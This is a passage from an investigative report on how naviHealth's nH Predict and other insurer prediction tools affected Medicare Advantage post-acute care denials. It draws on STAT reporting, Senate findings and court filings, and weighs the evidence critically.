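The documents explain how naviHealth measures function and which patients it treats as similar, but they do not give the formula that turns matched records into a number of days. It could be an average, a regression (an equation fitted to past cases) or a more complex machine learning model. The plaintiffs call nH Predict artificial intelligence and UnitedHealth calls it a data-driven support tool, but neither label shows what kind of calculation it performs. UnitedHealth opposed the plaintiffs' request for the tool's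 data, rules and source code, arguing that documents about its use would be enough to resolve a contract dispute.

Highmark tells facilities that several scientific studies have validated the tool, but does not name the studies. Studies of the Boston University measure could show that the function scores are reliable without showing that the length-of-stay forecasts are. Neither Highmark's guide nor Leibensberger's paper gives the typical error for an individual patient, and there seems to be no published independent test of the forecasts.

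In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked which predictive technologies the company uses, how it uses them and what limits it places on them. They also asked what it had done since October 2025 to keep such tools from unduly influencing clinicians, and what patients' average length of stay was before they received a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage.

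Determining whether UnitedHealth treats forecasts as limits would take individual patients' records rather than an average. Those records would need to show the forecast, the review dates, the date of the notice and the patient's condition on that date. If notices clustered around the forecast date even among patients who still needed daily skilled care, that would suggest the forecast was being used as a limit. UnitedHealth's account would be much stronger if most patients who received notices around that date had recovered. UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of the members they seek to represent and received no answer. Such a sample could settle much of the dispute if the records include each patient's forecast.

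## What employees and leaked documents say about pressure to follow the prediction

Current and former naviHealth employees say managers treated nH Predict's forecast as a target date, and care coordinators who kept patients longer risked discipline. Nearly all of this evidence comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman published in STAT in 2023, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, Herman recalls that he began work in November 2022, after a source who runs nursing homes complained that an algorithm allowed patients "only 17 days".

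### Forecasts in patients' files

For the first article, in March 2023, Ross and Herman read court filings, patients' records and confidential company documents, and interviewed doctors, lawyers, insurance executives and families. Their main case is Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. Her June 2019 forecast was 16.6 days, so she appears to be the patient whose Outcome Report Senate investigators also obtained.

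The article adds facts missing from the Senate's account. Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that month recorded that she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast while arguing that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

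Walter's file is the clearest public example of a physician citing the forecast in a decision to stop paying. It is hard to reconcile with naviHealth's statement to STAT that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". The medical director may have reached the same conclusion from other records. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth at the time.

Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, entered a nursing home on August 3, 2020, with a broken leg and a doctor's order to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict forecast a 15-day stay, to about August 18. The notice ending her coverage came a couple of days later, when staff still needed a mechanical lift to move her. She lost her first two appeals, and the independent reviewer found that she did not need daily skilled nursing. In November a judge disagreed and ordered full payment. Her bill had reached almost $40,000.

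### Coordinators overruled

The July 2023 article was the first to include accounts from inside naviHealth. Ross and Herman interviewed five former employees and read internal messages from 2021, the year after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought the company. Coordinators in at least two states had complained that medical directors were ending coverage for patients the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as a skilled service.

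A supervisor told the coordinators that one medical director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and advised them to keep documenting their cases. UnitedHealth's defence depends on medical directors judging each case individually, which a physician cannot do properly without reading the file. But the remark concerned only one physician, and a naviHealth manager told STAT that the company did not know of the complaints and trains its physicians to read every document. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer who helps Medicare patients, cautioned that without all the details, nobody could tell whether these denials broke the rules.

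According to the article, naviHealth also told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact forecast date. UnitedHealth has since acknowledged that the forecast helps set review dates, so the remaining dispute is over how freely coordinators could choose other dates. Patients must get at least two days' notice, so coverage can end on day 17 only if naviHealth decides by about day 15. The medical director therefore has to judge in advance whether the patient will be ready to leave, and can take the answer from the forecast.

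Several of the former employees found nH Predict useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs. One supported using it to get patients home sooner, since they face less risk of infection there. These employees objected to how managers applied it after the acquisition. A former medical reviewer described the new approach as "basically not using your clinical judgment".

### The 1 percent target

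In November 2023, Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth judged coordinators by how closely nursing home stays matched the forecast. They obtained confidential performance documents and interviewed three former coordinators, one of whom, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, agreed to be named. In 2022, coordinators had to keep stays within 3 percent of the forecast days. For 2023, naviHealth cut the margin to less than 1 percent. The new target appeared in one coordinator's written goals, under the instruction to "ensure appropriate utilization", and in a presentation to a larger group of staff.

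The target applied to the total for a coordinator's caseload, not to each patient. If ten patients had forecasts adding up to 100 days, a 1 percent target let them stay 101 days in total. One patient could stay a week past the forecast if others left early enough to make up for it. For a single patient with a 17-day forecast, 1 percent would be about four hours and 3 percent about 12 hours, and no one could plan discharges that precisely.

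The margin was still small. One coordinator had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a busy week. If each of the 27 had a 17-day forecast, the total would be 459 days and the margin 4.6 days. One patient who needed five extra days would exceed it. To meet the target, the coordinator would then have to hope that other patients left early or find some who could, so one patient's slow recovery could create pressure to shorten another's stay.

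Even a coordinator who did nothing wrong would sometimes miss such a target by chance. With 27 patients at a time and 17-day stays, a coordinator would see about 580 patients a year. Suppose the forecasts are right on average and actual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of nine days, about the spread among the five patients in the earlier example. The coordinator would then exceed a 3 percent margin in about 9 percent of years and a 1 percent margin in about 32 percent. The presentation gave results by month, and the chance of exceeding 1 percent in a given month would be about 45 percent.

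However, the 2023 target may have been looser than it looks. It counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. Suppose ten patients each have a 17-day forecast and one goes back to hospital after three days. The other nine could then stay an average of 18.7 days, 10 percent over the forecast, and the group would still meet the 1 percent limit. The 2022 document does not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the 1 percent target was not necessarily stricter than the earlier 3 percent one. Coordinators in the presentation met the target early in 2023 but went slightly over it in the summer.

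A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute the 1 percent figure but said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. According to the spokesperson, supervisors would look for the reasons if a coordinator missed the target, but they would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. Neither company said in these replies that it had dropped the target.

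The statement about individual patients is consistent with the documents, because a caseload total sets no limit for any one patient. The reference to company-wide data is harder to reconcile with a written goal for one coordinator. Lynch also said supervisors held her personally to 3 percent and then to 1 percent.

naviHealth had a business reason to shorten stays. When it began selling its services, it offered to manage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and to share any savings with the insurer. Patrick Conway, a former chief clinician of Medicare who ran the Optum unit overseeing naviHealth, wrote with colleagues in 2022 that it saved an average of more than 20 percent per episode of care. Conway argued that most people would rather recover at home and that nursing homes should send them there as soon as possible. That is a reasonable aim for patients who are ready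 to leave.

### From a missed target to dismissal

Employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned coordinators who tried to extend a stay past the forecast date or approve a more expensive facility. If a coordinator did so repeatedly, managers asked whether the coordinator needed retraining. Former employees said that missing the length-of-stay target could lead to discipline and possibly dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

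In spring 2023, naviHealth fired Lynch after putting her on a performance plan. She said it did so because she missed performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and filed paperwork late, which she blamed on her caseload. It is therefore unclear whether naviHealth would have fired her over length of stay alone. UnitedHealth said it considers many factors when it evaluates clinicians, mainly the overall quality of their work.

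Coordinators could still disagree with the forecast, but while following it required no explanation, departing from it meant collecting evidence, answering a supervisor's questions and accepting a worse score, with dozens of other patients waiting. Former staff also said that they often did not learn what happened to patients after discharge. They would hear about every stay that ran long but not about every patient who went home too soon, so they had little chance to find out when following the forecast had been a mistake.

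Lynch and the other former coordinators said that naviHealth refused most of their requests for more time. UnitedHealth says in its court filing that coordinators can approve further days themselves. Both accounts could be true if supervisors expected coordinators to refer any stay that went past the forecast, but no public document confirms this. These coordinators could recommend more care but had little power to obtain it. People in that position may stop asking, so a low number of overrides would not prove that they agreed with the tool.

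### Scripts for patients and nursing homes

naviHealth also gave coordinators instructions on how to talk about the forecast. According to Ross and Herman, one training document told them to discuss the tentative discharge date on the first visit, so that patients would not be "surprised" by a denial, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Coordinators had to log these conversations, and managers audited the logs. Early warning helps a family prepare. But it can also make a provisional date seem settled before anyone knows how quickly the patient will recover. Gloria Bent, whose husband had brain surgery in 2022, said that naviHealth gave her a discharge date before the nursing home's clinicians had even examined him. naviHealth said that its policy is to run the tool after that examination.

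Another document, updated soon after the May 2020 acquisition, gave coordinators answers to nursing homes' objections. If a home did not want to discharge a patient with a feeding tube, the coordinator was to reply that the tube must provide 26 percent of daily calories to count as skilled care. If a nurse said that a patient could not leave safely, the coordinator could answer that the forecast came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

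The first answer concerns a coverage rule, while the second assumes the average applies unless the nurse can prove that the patient is an exception. A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. If so, the question would be harmless as long as a good answer could change the decision, but the former coordinators doubted that it often could. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argued that building the forecast into performance goals conflicts with *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 ruling that entitles nursing home patients to an individual assessment of their need for therapy.

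### New notices after a successful appeal

Appeals also counted against coordinators. Lynch said a supervisor told her, "Your appeals are high", and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. At a 2023 meeting, another supervisor presented figures showing that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to patients' stays in the first several months of that year.

One former coordinator told Ross and Herman that her supervisor had instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, which allowed naviHealth to start another review. She said that a new denial followed "99.9%" of the time and that a win gave the patient three or four more days. Her percentage is an impression, and nobody has published a count. But the sequence she describes resembles what happened to Glennette Kell and to Bent's husband, Gary. Gary won two appeals in July 2022 and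 received a third denial a few days after the second win. He appealed again, lost, and went home with a fever. The next day he was in hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis. The article does not establish whether he already had the infection when naviHealth ended his coverage.

naviHealth gave two explanations for repeated denials. Sometimes an obstacle to discharge has gone, for example because the family has installed a ramp. In other cases naviHealth simply disagrees with the independent reviewer's finding that the patient still qualifies. The first is a good reason to look again. The second allows a company that has lost an appeal to keep acting on the view that the reviewer rejected. It would not satisfy the 2025 rule on repeat notices, because the patient's condition has not changed.

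naviHealth also asked coordinators to find out from patients why they had appealed. The company said that this helped it resolve problems and improve its service. One former coordinator refused to make the calls, saying that the question was "almost like a threat".

### Requests that coordinators could not approve

The December 2023 article dealt with prior authorization. Ross and Herman obtained internal rules and spoke to one current and one former employee. The rules listed requests for nursing facility care that front-line staff had to send straight to a medical director. The list covered most permanent nursing home residents, people with dementia that affected their therapy, people transferring from a long-term care hospital, and people with wounds. naviHealth later added exceptions, such as for residents with a new feeding tube or on intravenous antibiotics.

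These rules took away front-line staff's only formal power, which was to approve care, and did so regardless of any forecast. For example, a nurse at naviHealth could approve daily therapy for a woman with a broken hip if she lived in an apartment, but only a physician could approve it if she lived in a nursing home. The two employees said physicians denied most requests like the second, although neither knew the rate. naviHealth rejected that description but said it did not know the rate either.

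naviHealth said that these cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise. That would be a good reason for the referrals if the physicians often approved them. On November 8, 2023, managers told staff that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters". The company said that a standard internal review had found more cases that front-line staff could approve, and it denied that federal scrutiny had caused the change. Its explanation implies that some of the earlier referrals had been unnecessary. The current employee said that managers then asked staff to record approvals for nursing home residents in a spreadsheet. A spokesperson was unaware of any such instruction.

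### What others have been able to confirm

A sworn statement has since confirmed one part of the employees' account. Two of them told STAT that naviHealth had also used nH Predict to screen requests for admission to nursing facilities, and one said that this stopped in summer 2023. naviHealth avoided the question at the time. In a declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's February 2026 brief, Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, stated that from 2019 until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred such a request to a medical director. These were requests that a physician might deny. Druga says that naviHealth did not use the reports to deny care, but does not explain what they were for at that stage.

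Some documents that appear to confirm these claims only repeat them. The *Class Action Complaint* against Humana includes the 1 percent target and the claims about discipline, but it cites STAT for them. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), lawyers for Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs repeat their allegation that UnitedHealth disciplines or fires staff who depart from the forecast, while still asking for the disciplinary records that could prove it.

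STAT had at most about ten employee sources, and fewer if some spoke for more than one article. That is a tiny share of naviHealth's clinical staff. Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, and most of STAT's sources spoke anonymously. The performance documents are stronger evidence because they show the target without relying on anyone's memory, and the company did not deny that the target existed. But neither the interviews nor the documents show how often a coordinator wanted to extend a stay and gave up, or how often a medical director would have decided differently without the forecast.

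The accounts also end in December 2023, and there seem to be no comparable ones from later years. naviHealth changed its name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. It is not publicly known whether the company kept the 1 percent target.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce coordinators' personnel files, but the files may not show whether coordinators were disciplined. Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth Group, declared that the files generally leave out informal reprimands and the reasons for a dismissal. A file may show only a code for "voluntary" or "involuntary" departure. Monthly scores and supervisors' messages would be better evidence of whether coordinators lost their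 jobs for keeping patients too long.

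## What the Senate found in the insurers' internal records

Senate investigators obtained far more documents than STAT's reporters, who had worked from a small number, nearly all from naviHealth. In May 2023, the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, then led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for records on prior authorization. The subcommittee's majority staff read more than 280,000 pages of emails, minutes, presentations, contracts and training materials, and published their findings in October 2024.

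The companies also supplied yearly counts of requests and denials from 2019 to 2022 for each type of post-acute facility. Medicare did not collect these figures, so the public had never seen them. They cover requests for admission but not continued-stay reviews, which are the subject of most complaints about nH Predict.

### Denial rates by type of facility

This table gives the share of admission requests that each company initially denied, from the data the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained.

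| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare: skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare: inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare: long-term care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana: skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana: inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
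| Humana: long-term care hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS: skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS: inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS: long-term care hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

For the three types together, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. (Senate staff call this a 172 percent increase, but the two rates give 161 percent.) Multiplying the rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 denials in 2019 and 74,500 in 2022. Skilled nursing facilities account for about 60 percent of the increase. UnitedHealthcare denied 1 in 70 requests for them in 2019 and 1 in 8 in 2022.

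The company's denial rate for all care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent over the same period. Post-acute requests are a small part of the total, so a steep rise in denials of nursing care hardly affects the overall rate.

Even after its rise, UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate was no higher than its rivals'. By the same calculation, CVS denied about 26 percent of post-acute requests in 2022 and Humana about 25 percent. Humana's combined rate was high partly because a larger share of its requests were for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, and all three companies denied those far more often than requests for nursing facilities. UnitedHealthcare stood out for how fast its rates changed and for denying 71 percent of rehabilitation requests, when the other two denied about half.

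These rates do not show how many denials were wrong. UnitedHealthcare may have approved too many stays in 2019, denied too many in 2022, or both. Senate staff found no sign that Medicare Advantage members had become healthier in those years. Medicare's admission criteria also changed little, except that the government relaxed some during the pandemic. Looser criteria should have led to fewer denials, although they may also have encouraged hospitals to request places for less ill patients.

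### An approval tool that led to more denials

In early 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee that decides which services need prior authorization considered two new tools. The "HCE Auto Authorization Model", named after the company's Healthcare Economics department, either approved a request automatically or held it for a team of reviewers. It factored in how often the company already denied the service, the potential for "Fraud, Waste and Abuse", and how much the company would save by approving the request without a reviewer. The second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed reviewers to relevant evidence in a patient's file. In internal tests, it cut six to ten minutes from each review.

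At its April meeting, the committee heard that early tests of the auto-authorization model had led to "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the company had checked the increase and attributed it to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". In May, committee members raised concerns about the cost of more manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage division. They then tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether it should send more cases to reviewers.

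The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that clinicians still made the denials, but made more of them when they used the model. A tool can therefore increase denials even if it cannot issue them itself.

The company's explanation may be correct, since reviewers do miss evidence, but it accounts only for wrongful approvals. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve four requests in every hundred and wrongly deny four. A tool that helps them find only evidence against coverage could correct the four wrongful approvals, which would raise denials by four. If it also helped them find evidence for coverage, it could correct all eight errors and leave the number of denials unchanged. The Senate report doesn't give the size of the increase in UnitedHealthcare's tests or mention any check for patients whom reviewers had wrongly denied.

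It is also unclear whether the model ever handled post-acute requests. Senate staff describe it as sorting medical procedures, and the company was then planning to move post-acute care to naviHealth. The minutes are good evidence that the committee approved a tool it knew had raised denials, but they only weakly support the claim that this model caused the increase in denials of nursing care.

### Predicting who would appeal

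By late 2022, patients and hospitals were appealing many of naviHealth's denials and often winning. A group of UnitedHealthcare employees met on December 7 to discuss an artificial intelligence and machine learning "opportunity" for naviHealth. A director wrote that the aim was "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals and reversals. The group discussed collecting better clinical information at the start and using data on past appeals to identify cases likely to be appealed.

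At a follow-up meeting in January 2023, a naviHealth employee said that some requests still arrived through UnitedHealthcare's main portal, which was less likely than naviHealth's own checklist to collect everything a reviewer needed. Requests from the portal made up about 15 percent of naviHealth's prior authorizations. At the end of the meeting, participants left for later the questions of whether machine learning could flag likely appeals and what reviewers could do "to change the outcome of the appeal."

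Part of this plan would clearly help patients, because a better form would prevent denials caused by incomplete forms. In April 2022, naviHealth instructed staff who took requests by phone not to guide callers or give them answers to the questions, which may have worked against that benefit. The instruction could stop a hospital from tailoring its answers to get an approval, but it could also leave a caller unaware that an important fact was missing.

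Predicting which denials patients will appeal is different from predicting which denials are wrong. Suppose a plan denies 100 nursing requests, patients appeal 18 of them, and the plan reverses 17, which is close to the pattern the inspector general found for June 2024. If a model could identify those 18 in advance, the plan could approve them immediately. Those patients would get care sooner, and the plan would pay for only one more stay than before. But it could still deny the other 82, who would not appeal even though some of them qualified for care. Its records would show no appeals and no reversals, so a regulator who looked only at those figures would see nothing wrong.

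Senate staff raise a similar concern that the company may have focused on denials likely to be appealed instead of all wrongful denials. The emails do not show that anyone built such a model. Appeal records contain no information about wrongful denials that patients accept, so to find those, the company would also need doctors to re-examine a sample of cases that nobody appealed.

CVS had considered a similar model. A March 2020 presentation listed predicting the "volume of appeals" as a top priority, but the company never used the model. CVS may have wanted the forecast only to plan how many appeals staff it needed.

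### What CVS counted as a mistake

CVS's records show most clearly how an insurer can build its financial interests into a model. In 2019, the company was developing a model to predict whether its staff would approve a request for inpatient care. It trained the model on requests from 2017 and the first nine months of 2018, then tested it on requests from the next seven months.

The model could only approve requests. Each automatic approval would save some staff time, but CVS would have to pay for any stay that a reviewer would have denied. The company called such an approval a "mistake" and the resulting bill a "medical cost loss".

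CVS ran the test at two settings:

- "Maximize savings" approved requests only where the expected saving in staff time was greater than the expected cost of mistakes. It had a mistake rate of 1.5 percent and a net gain of about $3.6 million on requests from Medicare Advantage members.
- "Maximize auto-approvals" went on approving requests up to the point where the two amounts were expected to be equal. It had a mistake rate of 2.1 percent and a net loss of more than $400,000.

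The 0.6-percentage-point difference, across nearly half a million requests, added more than $8 million in medical costs. The net result worsened by only about $4 million, so the extra automatic approvals must have saved roughly $4 million in staff time.

In the test, "Maximize savings" did not deny anyone care, because staff would have reviewed every request the model did not approve. The other setting was meant to break even and came close, losing $400,000, or less than one dollar per request. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reported that CVS considered this setting "too catastrophic for the bottom line", but the test figures do not support such a strong description.

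CVS counted a mistake only when the model approved a request that its staff would have denied. Suppose a stroke patient met Medicare's criteria for a nursing facility and a CVS reviewer wrongly denied the request. If the model approved it, the approval would be correct under Medicare's rules, but CVS would record a mistake and a financial loss. If the model left the request for staff to deny again, CVS would record no error. The test treated past denials as correct, which is the problem Mello and colleagues warn about, and it gave no weight to care that patients wrongly went without.

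This definition had the largest effect on post-acute care. At the savings setting, the mistake rate was 0.5 percent for acute hospital admissions and 5.2 percent for post-acute admissions. A December 2019 presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage requests for inpatient care overall, but only 2.0 percent of those for post-acute care. Some gap was likely anyway, because CVS staff denied about 24 percent of post-acute requests that year, which made approvals harder to predict. But the more often staff wrongly denied a type of care, the riskier automatic approval would look, and the more of those requests would go back to the same staff.

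CVS told the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it did not use these models to decide admissions between 2019 and 2022. It introduced the model in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only. CVS said that references to maximizing approvals became less frequent as it focused on the savings setting, though it kept trying to approve more cases automatically. By the end of 2022, it projected that it was automatically approving 76 percent of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11 percent of requests for facility admissions and stays.

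Automation can also influence cases that staff decide. CVS said that human reviewers could see its tools' recommendations in a file, but that it did not direct them to read the recommendations or base decisions on them. A reviewer who knows that the software did not approve a request may still look harder for reasons to deny it.

### How much CVS saved by denying care

CVS recorded its savings on staff separately from its savings on care. According to the October 2022 estimates given earlier, denials saved $2.5 billion on care, while automated approvals could save at most $13.3 million on staff, a nearly 190-fold difference. Medicare Advantage members received 99,000 of the 225,000 denials, so denying their care would have saved about $1.1 billion if the average saving was the same for them.

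Some of that money would have paid for care that patients did not need, which prior authorization is meant to prevent. The estimate does not separate those cases from wrongful denials, but it shows why a company might be slow to give up reviews. The agenda for a March 2022 meeting described a "significant opportunity" in more automatic approvals. But CVS had "de-prioritized" a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

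CVS had also planned to handle more requests with fewer people. In January 2019, it expected requests for procedures in the division that includes Medicare Advantage to grow by 16 percent that year and the clinical team reviewing them to shrink from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28 percent more requests.

Senate staff also suggest that CVS put more post-acute care through prior authorization, because requests grew by 57.5 percent from 2019 to 2022 while membership grew by roughly 40 percent. But according to their own footnotes, CVS had always required approval for every inpatient stay, including post-acute stays, so it could not have extended the requirement to new facilities. Hospitals may have referred more patients instead. CVS's denials still rose from about 36,000 to 61,000 a year, although its denial rate hardly changed.

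In a January 2022 email exchange, a senior CVS employee listed "MD referral rate", the share of requests that go to a physician, among the year's goals. The employee's boss wanted to reduce only "unnecessary" referrals, but the reply implied that physicians' denial rates would help show whether this had succeeded. This raises a question about how CVS judged its physicians.

Managers have an ordinary reason to use that measure. Only physicians can deny requests, so every referral a physician approves looks like one a nurse could have handled. Fewer needless referrals would raise the physicians' denial rate, but so would physicians denying more of the same cases. If managers treat a high rate as success, a physician who often approves requests that nurses doubted makes the process look inefficient. The exchange does not show that CVS set physicians a target for the rate or tied their pay to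 it.

### A tool for shortening nursing stays

CVS bought another tool, Post-Acute Analytics, specifically to spend less on care. The vendor promised to monitor patients in real time "with AI technology", connected to their medical records, to optimize the use of skilled nursing facilities. CVS listed savings on medical costs as the tool's main source of value.

On April 21, 2021, a vice president told colleagues that she had about a week to find $19.5 million in savings for the Medicare business for 2022. Of the group's suggestions, the one that offered the largest saving was "Deploy PAA?", meaning the Post-Acute Analytics tool. A colleague wrote, "They need the moves fast for their bid". Senate staff take this to mean the bids that insurers send to Medicare each June for the next year's plans.

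CVS started with Ohio and Kentucky and had approved the tool for 16 states by late 2022. The company first expected to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but by November 2021 it projected $77.3 million. If the programme succeeded, CVS planned to set up a medical review team and judge the team partly by how much it reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities.

In the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations report, this is the strongest evidence that an insurer adopted a predictive tool mainly to spend less on post-acute care. Unlike the denial rates, it concerns patients already in a facility. But the savings are projections, and the report doesn't include the number of stays the tool shortened or any information about those patients' health. Real-time monitoring could show that a patient was ready to go home two days early, or it could help a reviewer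 find a reason to stop paying. CVS ended the programme in 2023.

### Humana's training sessions

Humana's records show that an insurer can pressure reviewers without an algorithm. The records mainly concern long-term care hospitals, where an average stay cost more than $47,000 in 2020.

In late 2019, a lead medical director revised the templates that Humana's reviewers used to explain decisions. The new wording was generally clearer and stated Medicare's criteria accurately. In an email, the director called the changes "important for denial purposes" and said the criteria for long-term care hospitals were among the main reasons Humana could defend its denials on appeal. A clear explanation also helps a patient challenge a denial, so the templates themselves are not evidence of wrongdoing.

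Humana held regular meetings at which reviewers discussed sample cases. In 2020, seven trained reviewers took part in each of two sessions on long-term care hospitals. They voted six to one to deny the first request and four to three to deny the second. More than 120 reviewers took part in each of two sessions in November and December 2021, and the correct answer in both was to deny.

The November presentation told reviewers that a nursing facility's refusal to take a patient whose care was complex or costly was not a reason to approve a long-term care hospital, since the patient could wait in an ordinary hospital until a place became available. The December presentation said that a long-term care hospital was a "high cost intervention" and needed the same careful thought as a risky or expensive procedure. It also suggested asking the patient's doctor the "surprise question", which in palliative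 medicine usually means whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died within a year.

Some Humana reviewers objected to letters that appeared to deny care because a patient might need hospice. Recommending hospice can move costs away from the insurer, because traditional Medicare pays for it, but it can also be good medical advice for someone who is dying. In June 2022, Humana made the reference to hospice optional, to be used only when it fit the patient's situation. A March 2023 training script for new physicians still suggested considering hospice, and said that the "vast majority" of requests for long-term care hospitals would not meet the criteria.

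Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. Senate staff link this 54 percent increase to the training. But 2020 is a poor baseline, because Humana suspended prior authorization in some areas during the pandemic. The 2022 rate was 7 percent higher than the 2019 rate. The training may have contributed, but the end of the suspensions could account for much of the rise since 2020.

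The staff found no evidence of how far Humana used prediction to deny care. They suggested that its contractors may have had more freedom to leave humans out of decisions, because a policy used "augmented intelligence" for Humana's own tools and "Artificial Intelligence" for those of other companies. This inference is weak because the same sentence in the policy extends the guidelines to those companies, where applicable.

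### Did naviHealth cause UnitedHealthcare's increase?

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that denials of nursing care "accelerated significantly" once naviHealth began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare. The subcommittee's staff call the denial rates troubling whether software or people produced them, and they do not claim to have proved that an algorithm was responsible.

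Even the date when UnitedHealth began using naviHealth is uncertain. Senate staff cite a March 2021 agenda saying that the Medicare Advantage division would be "moving" post-acute care to naviHealth, and they treat 2022 as naviHealth's first full year. In the Lokken lawsuit, UnitedHealth uses July 1, 2019. In her order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the judge wrote that the Senate report "confirmed" that denials more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Snowbeck (2026), in *Senators press healthcare insurers over denials*, reports that the judge dated this to 2019. Her order was about which documents the plaintiffs could see, and she did not decide what had caused the denials.

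Both dates could be right if naviHealth began in some regions in 2019 and took over the rest in 2021. Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, said that staff ran nH Predict reports on some admission requests from 2019, which fits a partial start. By January 2023, when naviHealth stopped managing several plans, its work included both prior authorization and continued-stay review, according to a UnitedHealthcare notice about those plans.

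If naviHealth started in July 2019, it was already involved for half of the year that Senate staff use as their starting point, and a fair comparison would need figures from 2018. If it started in 2021, it took over after the denial rate for nursing care had tripled in 2020. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth between these dates, in May 2020, and the rate rose faster each year after that. This fits the former employees' accounts of a change under the new owner, but it also fits a gradual expansion of naviHealth's role.

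The other insurers provide a rough comparison. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate for nursing care stayed between 4.5 and 7.1 percent. CVS denied 18 to 20 percent of requests throughout, and the Senate report does not link CVS to naviHealth. A naviHealth contract therefore did not always lead to a steep rise in denials, and an insurer could have a high denial rate without one. One weakness of the comparison is that Humana's count of requests may leave out those that naviHealth decided. Humana reported about 66,000 requests for nursing care in 2022, compared with 190,000 at CVS.

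About 40 percent of the additional denials at UnitedHealthcare were for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, rather than nursing facilities. UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. If so, the tool cannot have directly caused those denials, and stricter rules or reviewers are a better explanation. The same change could also have raised denials of nursing care.

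Denied patients may have gone home instead. In naviHealth's first full year, as the Senate dates it, UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home health care as in the year before. The company said it had begun requiring approval for some home care that previously did not need it, that Medicare had shortened its payment period from 60 days to 30, and that patients had come to prefer care at home. The first two changes could increase the number of requests without more people receiving care. The data do not show how many of these patients had first asked for a nursing facility. naviHealth was also trying to save money on home care. A January 2022 presentation about its home health programme in Georgia listed "reducing home health visits/episode" as a source of savings.

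The evidence is consistent with UnitedHealthcare deciding to examine post-acute requests more strictly and doing so at least partly through naviHealth. How much nH Predict contributed is unknown. Monthly denial rates for each region, with the date naviHealth took over there, would allow a much better test. If rates jumped in each region after the takeover, that would suggest naviHealth was responsible, whereas a simultaneous rise everywhere would suggest a company-wide policy. Separating the tool's effect from that of naviHealth's staff and rules would still require comparing similar requests handled with and without the forecast.

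### The insurers' replies and the letters of 2026

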